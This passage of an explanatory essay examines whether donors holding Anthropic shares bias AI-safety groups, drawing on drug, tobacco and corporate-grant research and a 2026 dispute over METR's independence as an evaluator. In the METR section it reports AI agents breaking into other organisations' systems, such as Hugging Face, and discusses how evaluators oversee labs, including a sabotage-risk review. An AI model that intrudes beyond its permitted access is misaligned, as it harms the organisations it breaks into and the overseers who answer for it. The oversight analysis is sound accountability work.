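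PauseAI US also did well in a 2024 vote in which Effective Altruism Forum users ranked charities to divide a pot of donations, though it narrowly missed getting a share. This suggests that ordinary members of the movement are more enthusiastic about the group than the movement's largest funder is. Most of those voters presumably own no lab shares, but voting on a small shared pot takes much less thought than committing millions of dollars.

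Others reject PauseAI's case without any obvious financial reason. One commenter told Elmore that she had not convinced him, that he had never received money from Coefficient, and that he did not think he adjusted his opinions to suit it. A grantmaker could therefore make the same decision as Coefficient because of their beliefs alone. Someone would have to survey many donors who worry about AI, and ask what they own, to find out whether holding shares in AI labs makes that decision more likely.

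### What happens when donors sell

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna transferred their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in early 2025, the closest a major donor has come so far to selling a stake. Moskovitz apparently supported PauseAI Global the following year, which is the order the interest explanation predicts. But the transfer was not a true sale, since the nonprofit may still hold the shares. His giving also went through new advisers in 2026, which could explain the grant without any change in his motives.

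Grants by Anthropic's employees will provide a better test of whether belief or financial interest guides their giving in 2027, when lock-ups end and donor-advised funds can sell the shares they hold. Suppose an employee recommends $2 million in grants while her account holds Anthropic shares, all of it to groups that accept frontier development. The fund's sponsor then sells the shares and buys an index fund. If she has also sold most of her own shares and her next $2 million goes to the same sort of group, belief is the likelier explanation. If she starts supporting groups that want a halt, financial interest may have influenced her earlier grants, or she may have changed her mind about AI.

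If hundreds of donors changed their giving in the same way soon after selling their shares, the change would be hard to explain by belief alone, though a single case would prove little. Researchers would need the donors' cooperation to find such a pattern, because sponsors of donor-advised funds don't have to publish the grants made from each account.

### How company money steers research in other fields

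Public health researchers have studied a similar problem for longer. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles on how corporate sponsors influence the way researchers choose and frame their questions. The industries covered included medicine, tobacco, food and biotechnology. In 19 of the articles, companies favoured questions about products, processes or activities they could sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018).

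For example, drug and device makers tend to fund research on drugs and devices, as Fabbri explained in Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. Food companies fund research on single nutrients more often than on whole diets, which helps them market manufactured products. Even if all of those studies were accurate, researchers would still learn much more about vitamins than about what people should eat.

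Fabbri also worked on another study, of projects sponsored by the food industry. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of poor health, while 10% looked at highly processed food. Someone who read all of them might conclude that lack of exercise was the bigger problem just because more of the studies were about it.

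The figure of 19 out of 36 counts articles that reported the pattern, and doesn't measure how much company money influenced any field. Researchers also disagree about whether it has much influence. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies found commercial ties had not significantly skewed university research. It also criticises the evidence on both sides for relying on case studies and on interviews with researchers, who may not notice what influenced their choice of topic. Staff at an AI safety group could also miss this influence if they chose their projects from among those they knew donors liked.

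When labs make grants themselves, they most closely resemble the corporate sponsors in the review. OpenAI's 2023 programme paid for research on how to control AI systems more capable than people, which presupposes that someone will build them. A researcher could do this work well and independently without asking whether anyone should. OpenAI had good reasons to want the research done, but it also had an obvious commercial interest in funding it rather than research on how to enforce a halt to AI development.

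The comparison fits Tallinn and Moskovitz less well. Food companies fund research partly to sell more food, whereas Tallinn and Moskovitz have committed to giving their money away, and both have apparently funded campaigners whose success could destroy much of Anthropic's value. But a donor's beliefs can narrow the questions a field studies as much as a company's sales plans can, and AI safety has fewer funders to fill the gaps. A nutrition researcher with no interest in selling anything can apply to a government agency. Governments also fund technical work on AI safety, but they are unlikely to pay groups to campaign for a halt, so those groups depend on the few private donors who want a halt or will fund people they disagree with.

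## Whether funded groups soften what they say

A donor's funding can also change what a group says. This influence is harder to detect than a donor's choice of groups, because it can happen without anyone asking for it and the people affected may not notice.

### How a group can censor itself

Suppose a nonprofit gets 80% of its $2 million annual budget from one foundation, which owns Anthropic shares. The nonprofit's researchers compare the labs' safeguards and find that Anthropic's are weaker than the company claims. The director must apply in two months to renew the foundation's grant. She has never discussed Anthropic with the foundation, but she knows some of its staff have friends at the company and guesses they will dislike the finding. She asks for another round of checks on the Anthropic chapter but not the others. The checks turn up a few ambiguities, and the description of Anthropic's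 claims changes from "misleading" to "could be clearer". The following year, a researcher who remembers the delay proposes a report on chip exports instead of another comparison of the labs.

Nobody at the foundation gave the director an instruction, and she could defend each decision, since extra checks are good practice and careful researchers avoid strong words. The bias comes from taking this extra care with only one company. She may also have misjudged the foundation, whose staff might have welcomed the finding. A donor who wants candour can still get less of it if grantees expect a bad reaction.

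The director's fear depends partly on what would happen if the grant ended. Her group would be short about $133,000 a month, so a reserve of $200,000 would last six weeks. If the foundation supplied only 30% of the budget and the group had $1 million in reserve, the shortfall would be $50,000 a month and the reserve would last 20 months, which would give her time to find another donor.

Longer grants also reduce the risk. A group on one-year grants always faces a renewal decision within a year, while a group on a three-year grant can publish most of its work well before the next decision. Having several donors helps less if they all follow the same adviser, because the group could lose all of them if it lost the adviser's approval.

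Funded groups also face pressure not to soften what they say. If readers catch an evaluator withholding criticism of a company, the evaluator loses the reputation that makes its work useful, and staff who joined because they fear AI may quit or complain publicly. But these pressures work best against large omissions, because outsiders have no way to find out if a director changes one word in a draft.

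### What sponsorship does to drug studies

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsors affect research, because companies and independent funders pay for thousands of similar trials. In 2017, Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. It pooled results from 75 papers comparing company-funded and independently funded studies of drugs and medical devices.

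Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, with an interval of 1.19 to 1.51. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, 67 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. They couldn't tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harmful side effects, because only four papers had usable data.

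The sponsored studies did no worse than independent ones on the usual quality checks, and were somewhat better at hiding from participants or researchers who was getting the treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, with a risk ratio of 0.83. If conclusions matched results in 90 of every 100 independent studies, they would match in only about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies.

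A group could test a model competently and publish every figure, but describe the results more favorably than the figures justify. This mismatch is relevant to AI safety because policymakers and journalists often read only a report's summary.

*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports several ways that reviewers say a sponsor can influence a study: framing the question, designing or running the study to suit its product, choosing how to analyse the data, reporting only the good results, or putting "spin" on the conclusions. For example, a company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival, or end the trial before side effects have time to appear. Sismondo (2021) writes in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that Merck used most of the available design techniques across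 its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib.

Sponsors do not always inflate results, however. In animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, independent studies found larger benefits than industry-sponsored ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Even so, 18 of 19 sponsored studies drew conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be chance. One possible explanation is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials needs to know if its drug works, but still wants to describe it favourably in public. A lab that commissions a test of its own model may have the same mixed motives.

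### Why a foundation's grant is different

The Cochrane figures measure more than the effect of money because, as Sismondo puts it, "funding is rarely just funding". Drug companies and their contractors usually design the sponsored trials, run them, analyse the data and write the articles, even when academics are listed as authors. About 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms rather than independent researchers.

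A foundation that gives a safety group an unrestricted grant does none of that work, so the risk ratio of 1.27 cannot be used to estimate how much Good Ventures' money affects its grantees. The ratio is more relevant to evaluations that the labs commission.

The medical evidence is less certain when a company pays the people making a judgement but doesn't control their work. Doctors who write treatment guidelines often have financial ties to drug companies. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* reports a 2020 review which found that guidelines with such conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to make favourable recommendations. The confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be large or zero. Sismondo is more confident that these conflicts lead committees to favour the companies.

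Medicine also offers a clue about the effects of relying on a single funder. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of the industry-sponsored trials paid for entirely by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. A second funder may have made the researchers more candid, but the gap could also arise if companies tend to share the cost of trials that are less likely to succeed.

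### Passive smoking and authors' ties to tobacco

Reports on AI policy often weigh other people's evidence, so studies of review articles offer a closer comparison than studies of drug trials. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke harms health. They counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if the authors had taken its money or joined activities it sponsored.

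Of the 31 reviews by affiliated authors, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Barnes and Bero also considered the articles' quality, topic, year and whether they had been peer reviewed. None of these factors explained the conclusions once affiliation was taken into account.

These authors had much the same research to draw on, so the gap between their conclusions shows how far people can differ when they choose which studies to trust, but not that the money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies had good reason to recruit scientists who already doubted the danger, so selection could explain some or even most of the gap. Either way, an official who read all 106 reviews would have been misled, because more than a third denied a real danger and most of those had industry-linked authors.

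In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) compares groups that want to evaluate AI labs to a hypothetical case in the oil industry. He asks how people would feel if a charity connected to BP and Shell's investors funded the organisations checking those companies. He thinks the funding structure matters more than individual donors' intentions or their decision to move shares into charitable vehicles. The comparison is a good argument that such funding looks bad, since many reasonable outsiders would distrust the oil arrangement. It is weaker evidence that the evaluators' findings are biased, because a charity's staff may not know or care what would help the companies.

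### Company grants to nonprofits

The closest measured comparison is with US corporate foundations, which fund nonprofits without running their work. US federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments on them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with the foundations' grants to see whether nonprofits joined the same debates as their donors.

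In the year after a grant, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that its corporate donor had also commented on. For example, a 5% chance of commenting would rise to about 9%. The nonprofit's comments also resembled the company's more closely than other groups' comments did. When a recent grantee had commented too, the agency's explanation of the final rule tended to use language closer to the company's.

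Shared beliefs could explain why donors and grantees generally resemble each other. To account for this, the researchers compared the same company and nonprofit in years with and without a recent grant, as they explained in ProMarket, a publication on economics and politics. The pair's comments were most similar just after a grant. If shared views were the only cause, the comments should have been about as similar in both kinds of year.

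The researchers offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change their comments in return for money, which the researchers call "comments for sale". Or a company may give money to a group that already agrees with it just before an important rule comes up, so that the group can afford to comment. The researchers consider this second explanation possible, but say it would require companies to target their grants very precisely. Even if it is right, an agency that did not know about the grant could mistake the nonprofit's comment for independent support.

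One case shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. Bank of America gave the Greenlining Institute, which works for communities of color, $150,000 in 2010. The next year, both submitted comments objecting that a proposed mortgage rule went too far. Greenlining told Chicago Booth, for *Lobbying's Secret Frontier*, that funding had never influenced its advocacy and that it saw similar comments from banks as proof that its own advice was working. The two comments alone do not show which organisation had persuaded the other.

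A group can also change its tone after receiving a gift without conditions. The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists on those terms. Bertrand and colleagues describe how the association, which had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, then called the scientific evidence "unclear". The dentists might have changed their minds for other reasons, but the change is consistent with a gift influencing its recipient without any instruction from the donor.

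These findings suggest that funding could soften what AI safety groups say even though donors don't edit their reports. But the companies in the study wanted particular rules changed, and their foundations may have chosen grants to help with that. By contrast, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have given away their Anthropic shares, and Coefficient Giving's staff choose most of its grants.

Researchers could apply the same method to AI safety groups by comparing what each group says about Anthropic before and after a grant from a donor with a stake in the company. They would have trouble finding enough years without grants, because some groups have depended on the same funder since they began. They would also need to separate the effect of a grant from changes at Anthropic, which might deserve more criticism in some years than in others.

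### Softness towards Anthropic and exaggeration of danger

A drug company nearly always prefers the finding that its drug works, but it is harder to say which findings would please an AI lab's shareholders. If an evaluator reported that a new Claude model can break into company networks, the report could delay the model's release or prompt strict rules, which would cost Anthropic money. It could also persuade cybersecurity firms that Claude is the best model to buy, or lead to rules that Anthropic can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't.

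Some evidence suggests that public fear is bad for labs. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported a February 2026 poll of voters in competitive congressional districts, run by a group that campaigns on AI policy. Asked to choose between banning AI development and leaving it unregulated, 62% of voters in the House districts preferred a ban and 20% no regulation. Voters strongly preferred safeguards to either extreme when offered them, but a lab's shareholders would still have reason to worry about warnings that pushed more people towards a ban.

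When a critic complained that Dario Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, Amodei replied that the main cause was "a crisis of trust", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He thought companies would have to earn that trust through real benefits, such as curing cancer. If Amodei is right, warnings do less damage to public support for labs than his critic claims, and a shareholder has less reason to want safety groups to keep quiet.

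Donors' money could therefore bias safety groups toward criticizing Anthropic too gently, for instance by describing a broken promise as a reasonable update, or toward exaggerating the danger of AI. The second bias could arise even if nobody owned shares. If a group raised $5 million to study whether AI could help terrorists and found that it couldn't, the group might struggle to raise another $5 million from donors who care about that danger.

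People's views about AI affect which bias they notice. Bak-Coleman calls claims that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank" claims, so a field that makes them looks alarmist to him. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks the danger is real and accuses the same funders of protecting a company that adds to it.

The two biases can occur together. A report claiming that AI is extremely dangerous and that Anthropic is the company best able to handle it could suit an Anthropic shareholder and still be correct. Readers would need to check the two claims separately, because evidence for one would not support the other.

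Anthropic's chief executive publishes alarming essays about AI, so an alarming report about AI in general is poor evidence that a group is independent of the company. Criticism of OpenAI is also poor evidence, since it could help Anthropic win customers. Better evidence comes from cases where Anthropic had something to lose and a group with financial links to its investors had to decide what to say.

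### What funded groups have said about Anthropic

One such occasion was the 2024 debate over California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and let the state sue them in some cases. In July, Anthropic asked for major changes before it would support the bill. Among other things, it wanted the state to penalise companies mainly after a disaster instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand. Legislators made some of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

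The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill. Its sister charity, the Center for AI Safety, had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). So a group closely linked to Moskovitz's money was promoting a bill that a company he had invested in wanted to weaken.

This is fairly good evidence that such a group could oppose Anthropic on an important law. It is less useful for judging whether the group held back in criticising the company. The bill's supporters needed votes, so even a group with no ties to Anthropic might have accepted changes and avoided attacking a lab it could still win over.

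Another test came on 24 February, when Anthropic (2026) released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped the promise, implied in earlier versions, to pause development if Anthropic could not make its models acceptably safe. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to bind the company alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic said it would keep to its original commitments if it had a large lead over its rivals.

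The change suited shareholders, because a pause could have lost Anthropic customers and revenue. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, criticised the change within days. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote that the earlier policy's principle of not building what a company cannot confidently make safe "is dead". He also accused Anthropic of playing word games by writing that it "cannot" make some commitments alone, when "will not" would be more accurate. He accepted that Anthropic's argument was logical on its own terms, and in the same article he praised the company for resisting the Pentagon's demands over how the military could use Claude.

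Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance research group GovAI, were kinder. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they wrote that their first reaction was "rather negative" but that their view improved as they studied the policy. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other labs might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that if the problem is that no lab can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation. They added that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework" because outside review would be rare.

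GovAI had received most of its funding from Open Philanthropy, according to GovAI's *Conflict of interest*, which also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a main funder. Williams and Freund explain what changed their minds, so even readers who suspect the funders' influence can check their reasons. The old promise was weaker than many people believed, because an escape clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals did not match them. The new policy also requires regular risk reports, including on some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The two researchers concluded that openly dropping a promise was better than keeping one that Anthropic would not honour.

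Their reasoning could be sound even if funding had made them more willing to look for it. The difference between their verdict and Hashim's is more informative, since both worked for organisations that depended heavily on the same funder. The funder evidently did not impose one opinion on both. The two organisations also do different jobs. A journalist gains readers and respect by criticising powerful companies, while a policy researcher may hope to advise them and so has a reason for restraint unrelated to donors. GovAI also has a personal link to a different lab through its founder, who chairs its advisory board and works at Google DeepMind.

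The harshest criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, which Jaan Tallinn helps to fund. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes him as writing that he would "feel pretty betrayed" if he had ever had the slightest faith in Anthropic's policy. Someone replied by asking where he had called the policy empty beforehand, since he was claiming credit for it.

The table sets out these positions. Williams, Freund and Yudkowsky were giving their own opinions, which may not be their organisations'.

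| Group | Funder linked to Anthropic | Public position |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Open Philanthropy, through grants to its sister charity | Co-sponsored SB 1047, which Anthropic would not support without changes |
| Transformer | Coefficient Giving | Condemned the loss of the pause promise |
| GovAI | Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Two researchers listed serious concerns but became more positive overall |
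| MIRI | Tallinn, and Open Philanthropy in earlier years | Its co-founder called the policy empty |

Yudkowsky's bluntness is limited evidence that funded groups speak freely. Tallinn supported MIRI knowing that its leaders think nobody should build frontier AI, so they had little reason to expect him to punish them for attacking Anthropic. Groups are most likely to soften what they say if they usually get on well with Anthropic and don't know how their donors would react to a serious attack on it. GovAI's article is more relevant to those groups, but one article can't establish how they generally behave.

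Security incidents provide another test, because an investigator has to decide how severely to judge a specific failure. When Redwood Research, a Coefficient grantee, investigated the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, it could criticise OpenAI harshly without hurting Anthropic's shareholders. A fair test would compare that work with how Redwood treated Anthropic's own security incidents in the same year, given similar access in both cases. Otherwise, a milder report on Anthropic might only mean that the investigators had seen less.

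### Why published criticism cannot reveal what a group withheld

Public criticism of Anthropic by groups with lab-linked donors can disprove the claim that such groups never attack the company. It can also show how specific they are willing to be and whether they keep criticising Anthropic after a new grant, but it can't show what they decided not to publish.

Published criticism doesn't show what a group held back. Suppose one group finds four serious problems with Anthropic in a year and publishes them all, while another finds ten and leaves out the six most likely to upset its main donor. Both groups would have published four criticisms, and they would look equally brave. The table of positions also leaves out any group that said nothing about the dropped promise. Such a group might have been afraid of its donors, or it might have been busy with something else.

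Medical researchers have sometimes been able to see what drug companies left out of medical journals. Companies had to submit their antidepressant trials to regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers compared those trials with the published ones and found that companies were much more likely to publish the successes, as Sismondo recounts. Internal documents from Forest Laboratories, exposed through lawsuits, showed that employees had managed the publication of a trial of the antidepressant citalopram, and that the published claims went beyond what its data could support.

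AI safety groups do not have to register their studies with a regulator, and their drafts usually stay private. A group could publish its plans before starting a project, so that readers could notice if a promised chapter on Anthropic never appeared. Former staff could describe findings that their managers dropped. But even the emails of the director who ordered extra checks might not show whether funding influenced her. They would contain sensible questions about a chapter that was in fact ambiguous, and she might believe she would have asked the same questions about any other lab.

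## The 2026 dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 the argument about donors turned into a political fight over METR, the third-party evaluator that Anthropic had picked to investigate its security failures. Critics claimed that METR depended indirectly on money from Anthropic's shares and so could not judge the company fairly. Some of the ties they described are on the public record, but the most damaging alleged tie, that Anthropic in effect pays METR, is not.

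### How the dispute began

On 9 September, Anthropic said it had found a fourth incident of its AI models hacking into another organisation's systems. It had been searching 141,006 test sessions for such cases since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and had missed some sessions the first time. It had engaged METR to investigate. According to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed.

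Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei gave METR, which already had the investigation, as an example and said Anthropic would adopt the arrangement without waiting for its rivals.

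Bass published his post on 14 September and called for a Congressional investigation. By 16 September the New York Post had made claims about METR's people, and The Blaze repeated them in *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026). METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose leader, Paul Christiano, once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties to effective altruism at university, and several of her staff came from Oxford, where the movement is strong.

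Journalists also cited up to $752,000 from Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.515 million that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave ARC in 2022.

### The alleged chain from Anthropic's shares to METR

Bass's argument starts with the Anthropic shares that Dustin Moskovitz gave to a nonprofit. He says that Good Ventures holds the shares and funds most of the network around METR, so METR has too much to lose by disrupting Anthropic's growth. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

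In the table, "documented" means someone involved or a public record confirms the link. "Inferred" means the link fits the evidence but nobody has confirmed it, and "unsupported" means the public evidence is missing or points the other way.

| Claimed link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz gave Anthropic shares to a nonprofit | Documented | He and a spokesperson have said so |
| Good Ventures holds those shares | Inferred | He called the recipient "our foundation", but the latest filing does not name Anthropic |
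| The shares are most of Good Ventures' assets | Unsupported | Published figures make this possible only at the top of their range |
| Open Philanthropy funded METR's parent in 2022 | Documented | It gave ARC $1.515 million |
| Good Ventures is METR's main funder today | Unsupported | METR does not list it as a supporter |
| Tallinn's fund supports METR | Documented | METR names the fund |
| Anthropic pays METR | Unsupported | METR takes no money from labs, though it uses free tokens |
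| METR would fail if Anthropic did | Unsupported | Nobody has shown how much of METR's money depends on Anthropic |

The link between Good Ventures and METR is the weakest in the chain. METR's funding statement names more than a dozen supporters, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. The list ends with "many others", so either may still be a supporter. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, an automatically generated profile of the charity, also reports that no single source provided half or more of METR's revenue.

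Money from Good Ventures could still reach METR through an intermediary. METR's supporters include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, as well as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Moskovitz joined as a donor in 2026. An outsider can't trace one donor's dollars through a pool unless the managers publish who paid in and how they divided the money. Bass may therefore be right that some of Moskovitz's money reaches METR, but he has not shown how much, and his argument depends on the amount being large.

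The 2022 grant is a more direct link, though an old one. METR was then ARC's evaluations team, and it became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Moskovitz had already invested in Anthropic, so the grant came from a donor with a stake in the company. METR says the grant was behind a firewall meant to keep it from influencing METR's work. Outsiders can confirm the grant much more easily than they can check how well the firewall worked. Even if ARC had spent the whole grant on evaluations, it would equal about 2% of the $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August 2026.

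Tallinn's support is the best-documented current funding link between an Anthropic investor and METR. In 2026, his fund offered METR roughly $2 million, mostly as matching money, well above the $752,000 reported in the press. The critics could also have put more emphasis on Schmidt Sciences, another of METR's listed supporters. Its co-founder Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021, in the same round as Tallinn and Moskovitz. METR does not publish the size of Schmidt Sciences' grant.

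In November 2024, METR's team directory included a page for Holden Karnofsky, who was then at Open Philanthropy. METR disclosed there that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei. This is a clearer conflict of interest than anything in Bass's chain of foundations because it involves a specific person with a disclosed stake. The disclosure does not show that Karnofsky took part in any assessment of Anthropic.

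Bass extends his charge to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, arguing that the same donors pay Tarbell to publicise the dangers of AI and METR to offer the solution. Protos reports that Coefficient's records show two grants to Tarbell totalling $3.7 million. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its reporting. Bass has not shown that METR has the same main funder, or that anyone coordinated the two groups' work.

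### Who committed the $71 million

The most important missing fact in the dispute is who promised METR how much, and METR's public statements do not include it. In the 14 August entry of its *Updates*, METR announced around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months and listed the projects they will pay for, but named no donors. Its funding statement names supporters but gives no amounts. Bass would have a much stronger case if one donor with Anthropic shares had promised $50 million, and almost no case if ten donors with no stake in a lab had promised about $7 million each.

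METR may have reasons for not publishing the breakdown, such as a donor's wish for privacy. METR (2026) says it sorts sensitive information, including details of funding and its relationships with labs, into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". This policy makes sense for a group that holds labs' secrets, but when it is applied to funding, readers have to take METR's word that its donors are independent enough.

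Protos doubled the six-month figure of $71 million to get "annualized funding commitments of $142M" and described this as a large budget. Large donations are much less regular than monthly subscription payments, so METR could raise $71 million in one half of the year and very little in the next. Doubling can work for a subscription business because its next six months will probably look like the last.

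A commitment can also cover several years. Suppose a foundation promises an evaluator $60 million over four years, and other donors give it $11 million for the coming year. The evaluator has $71 million in commitments but only $26 million to spend in the first year and $15 million in each of the next three, unless it raises more. Doubling the commitments would give $142 million, more than five times what it could spend in the first year. METR has not published the schedule for its own commitments, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for METR.

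The available figures for METR's spending are far below $142 million. Impala gives an operating budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million for 2025. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* attributes the same revenue to the 2024 tax filing, so the figures may be a year older. METR has grown since then, but Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that it had only about 35 employees when Barnes spoke to Business Insider. Even if METR had paid all 35 the highest salary in its job advertisements, $503,000, its salary bill would have been under $18 million.

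Barnes said that METR had plenty of money but was struggling to find enough researchers. Such a group can afford to turn down or lose a donor. At METR's old budget of $8.2 million, $71 million would last more than eight years, and at three times that budget it would last almost three. This makes METR less likely to collapse along with Anthropic, unless the donors planned to pay their commitments out of Anthropic shares.

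### METR's reply

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it also takes no compensation for assessing risks from frontier models, including when it reviews a lab's own risk assessment. This separates it from evaluators that labs pay. Its income comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. An early large funder was the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put METR's share at about $17 million, out of $38 million for joint work with the research organisation RAND.

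METR's *Why donate?* also rules out donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which covers executives as well as junior staff. The phrase "at the direction of" extends the rule to grants from donor-advised funds, though METR, like Tarbell, can apply it there only if it learns who recommended the grant.

The rule used to be looser. In an earlier forum post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By tightening the rule, METR has given up a share of what may become the largest source of money in AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with Bass's portrayal of an organisation trying to get rich from Anthropic's growth.

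But the rule covers employees, not investors. Tallinn and Moskovitz can own shares in Anthropic, or support charities that do, and still give to METR. The published wording also doesn't mention former employees, who may hold as many shares as current ones. An employee's gift to a pooled fund might also reach METR if the fund's managers chose METR without direction from her.

The labs give METR free tokens, and METR calls the amount "significant". A small evaluator might need $180,000 to $650,000 in credits each year, which would be roughly 2–8% of an $8.2 million budget. METR probably uses more, because it uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. As with other evaluators, losing access to unreleased models would hurt METR more than losing the free tokens.

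### Criticisms that do not depend on Bass's chain

Two days after Bass's post, Gyges (2026) argued in the newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one. Gyges made three objections to Amodei's proposal: METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

The first objection draws on METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. By that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks METR understates the problem.

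Accounting firms can follow strict rules because there are enough accountants that a firm can usually find one who has never met the client. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked at a lab or trained with people who did. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. This shortage may explain why METR uses people with social ties to the labs, but it gives outsiders no extra reason to trust those people's judgement of a friend's work.

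Barnes's difficulty hiring supports the objection about staffing. Amodei proposed embedding evaluators permanently in every frontier lab, and METR's roughly 35 staff would have to do this alongside their research, incident investigations and reviews. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees. METR could send a few people to each lab, but they would see only a small part of what happened there.

The objection about authority would remain even if METR had no donors with shares and no friends at Anthropic. Amodei cited banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't dismiss them over their findings. METR's agreement, by contrast, expired after eight weeks unless Anthropic agreed to extend it. METR has itself warned against overstating its role. After its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, it wrote that it had not audited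 either model and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight.

Bak-Coleman broadened the argument in November, in response to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, said that labs should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He traced the links between the forum's members, the labs and effective altruist charities, and found the same people moving among them. For example, Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board and was once its chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluation group.

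Bak-Coleman then judged METR by its own conflict-of-interest policy, under which staff should imagine publishing full details of any conflict and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would then have "materially less trust in the assessment". He thinks many people would if they saw how the evaluators' funding worked.

The test he quotes is about staff who work on an assessment, and he extends it to donors. That seems fair, since a reader who would distrust an analyst with Anthropic shares might also distrust one whose salary depends on someone else's Anthropic shares. But a reader needs full details to apply the test, and METR has not published how much each donor gives. A reader might be unconcerned if Tallinn supplied 2% of METR's budget, but might react very differently if he supplied 40%. An official deciding whether to write METR into a law would need to know his share, however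 good METR's reports are.

### What METR has found against the labs

METR has repeatedly published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage (METR 2026). METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. It also said that its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. A company doesn't have that evidence when it is deciding whether to release a new model.

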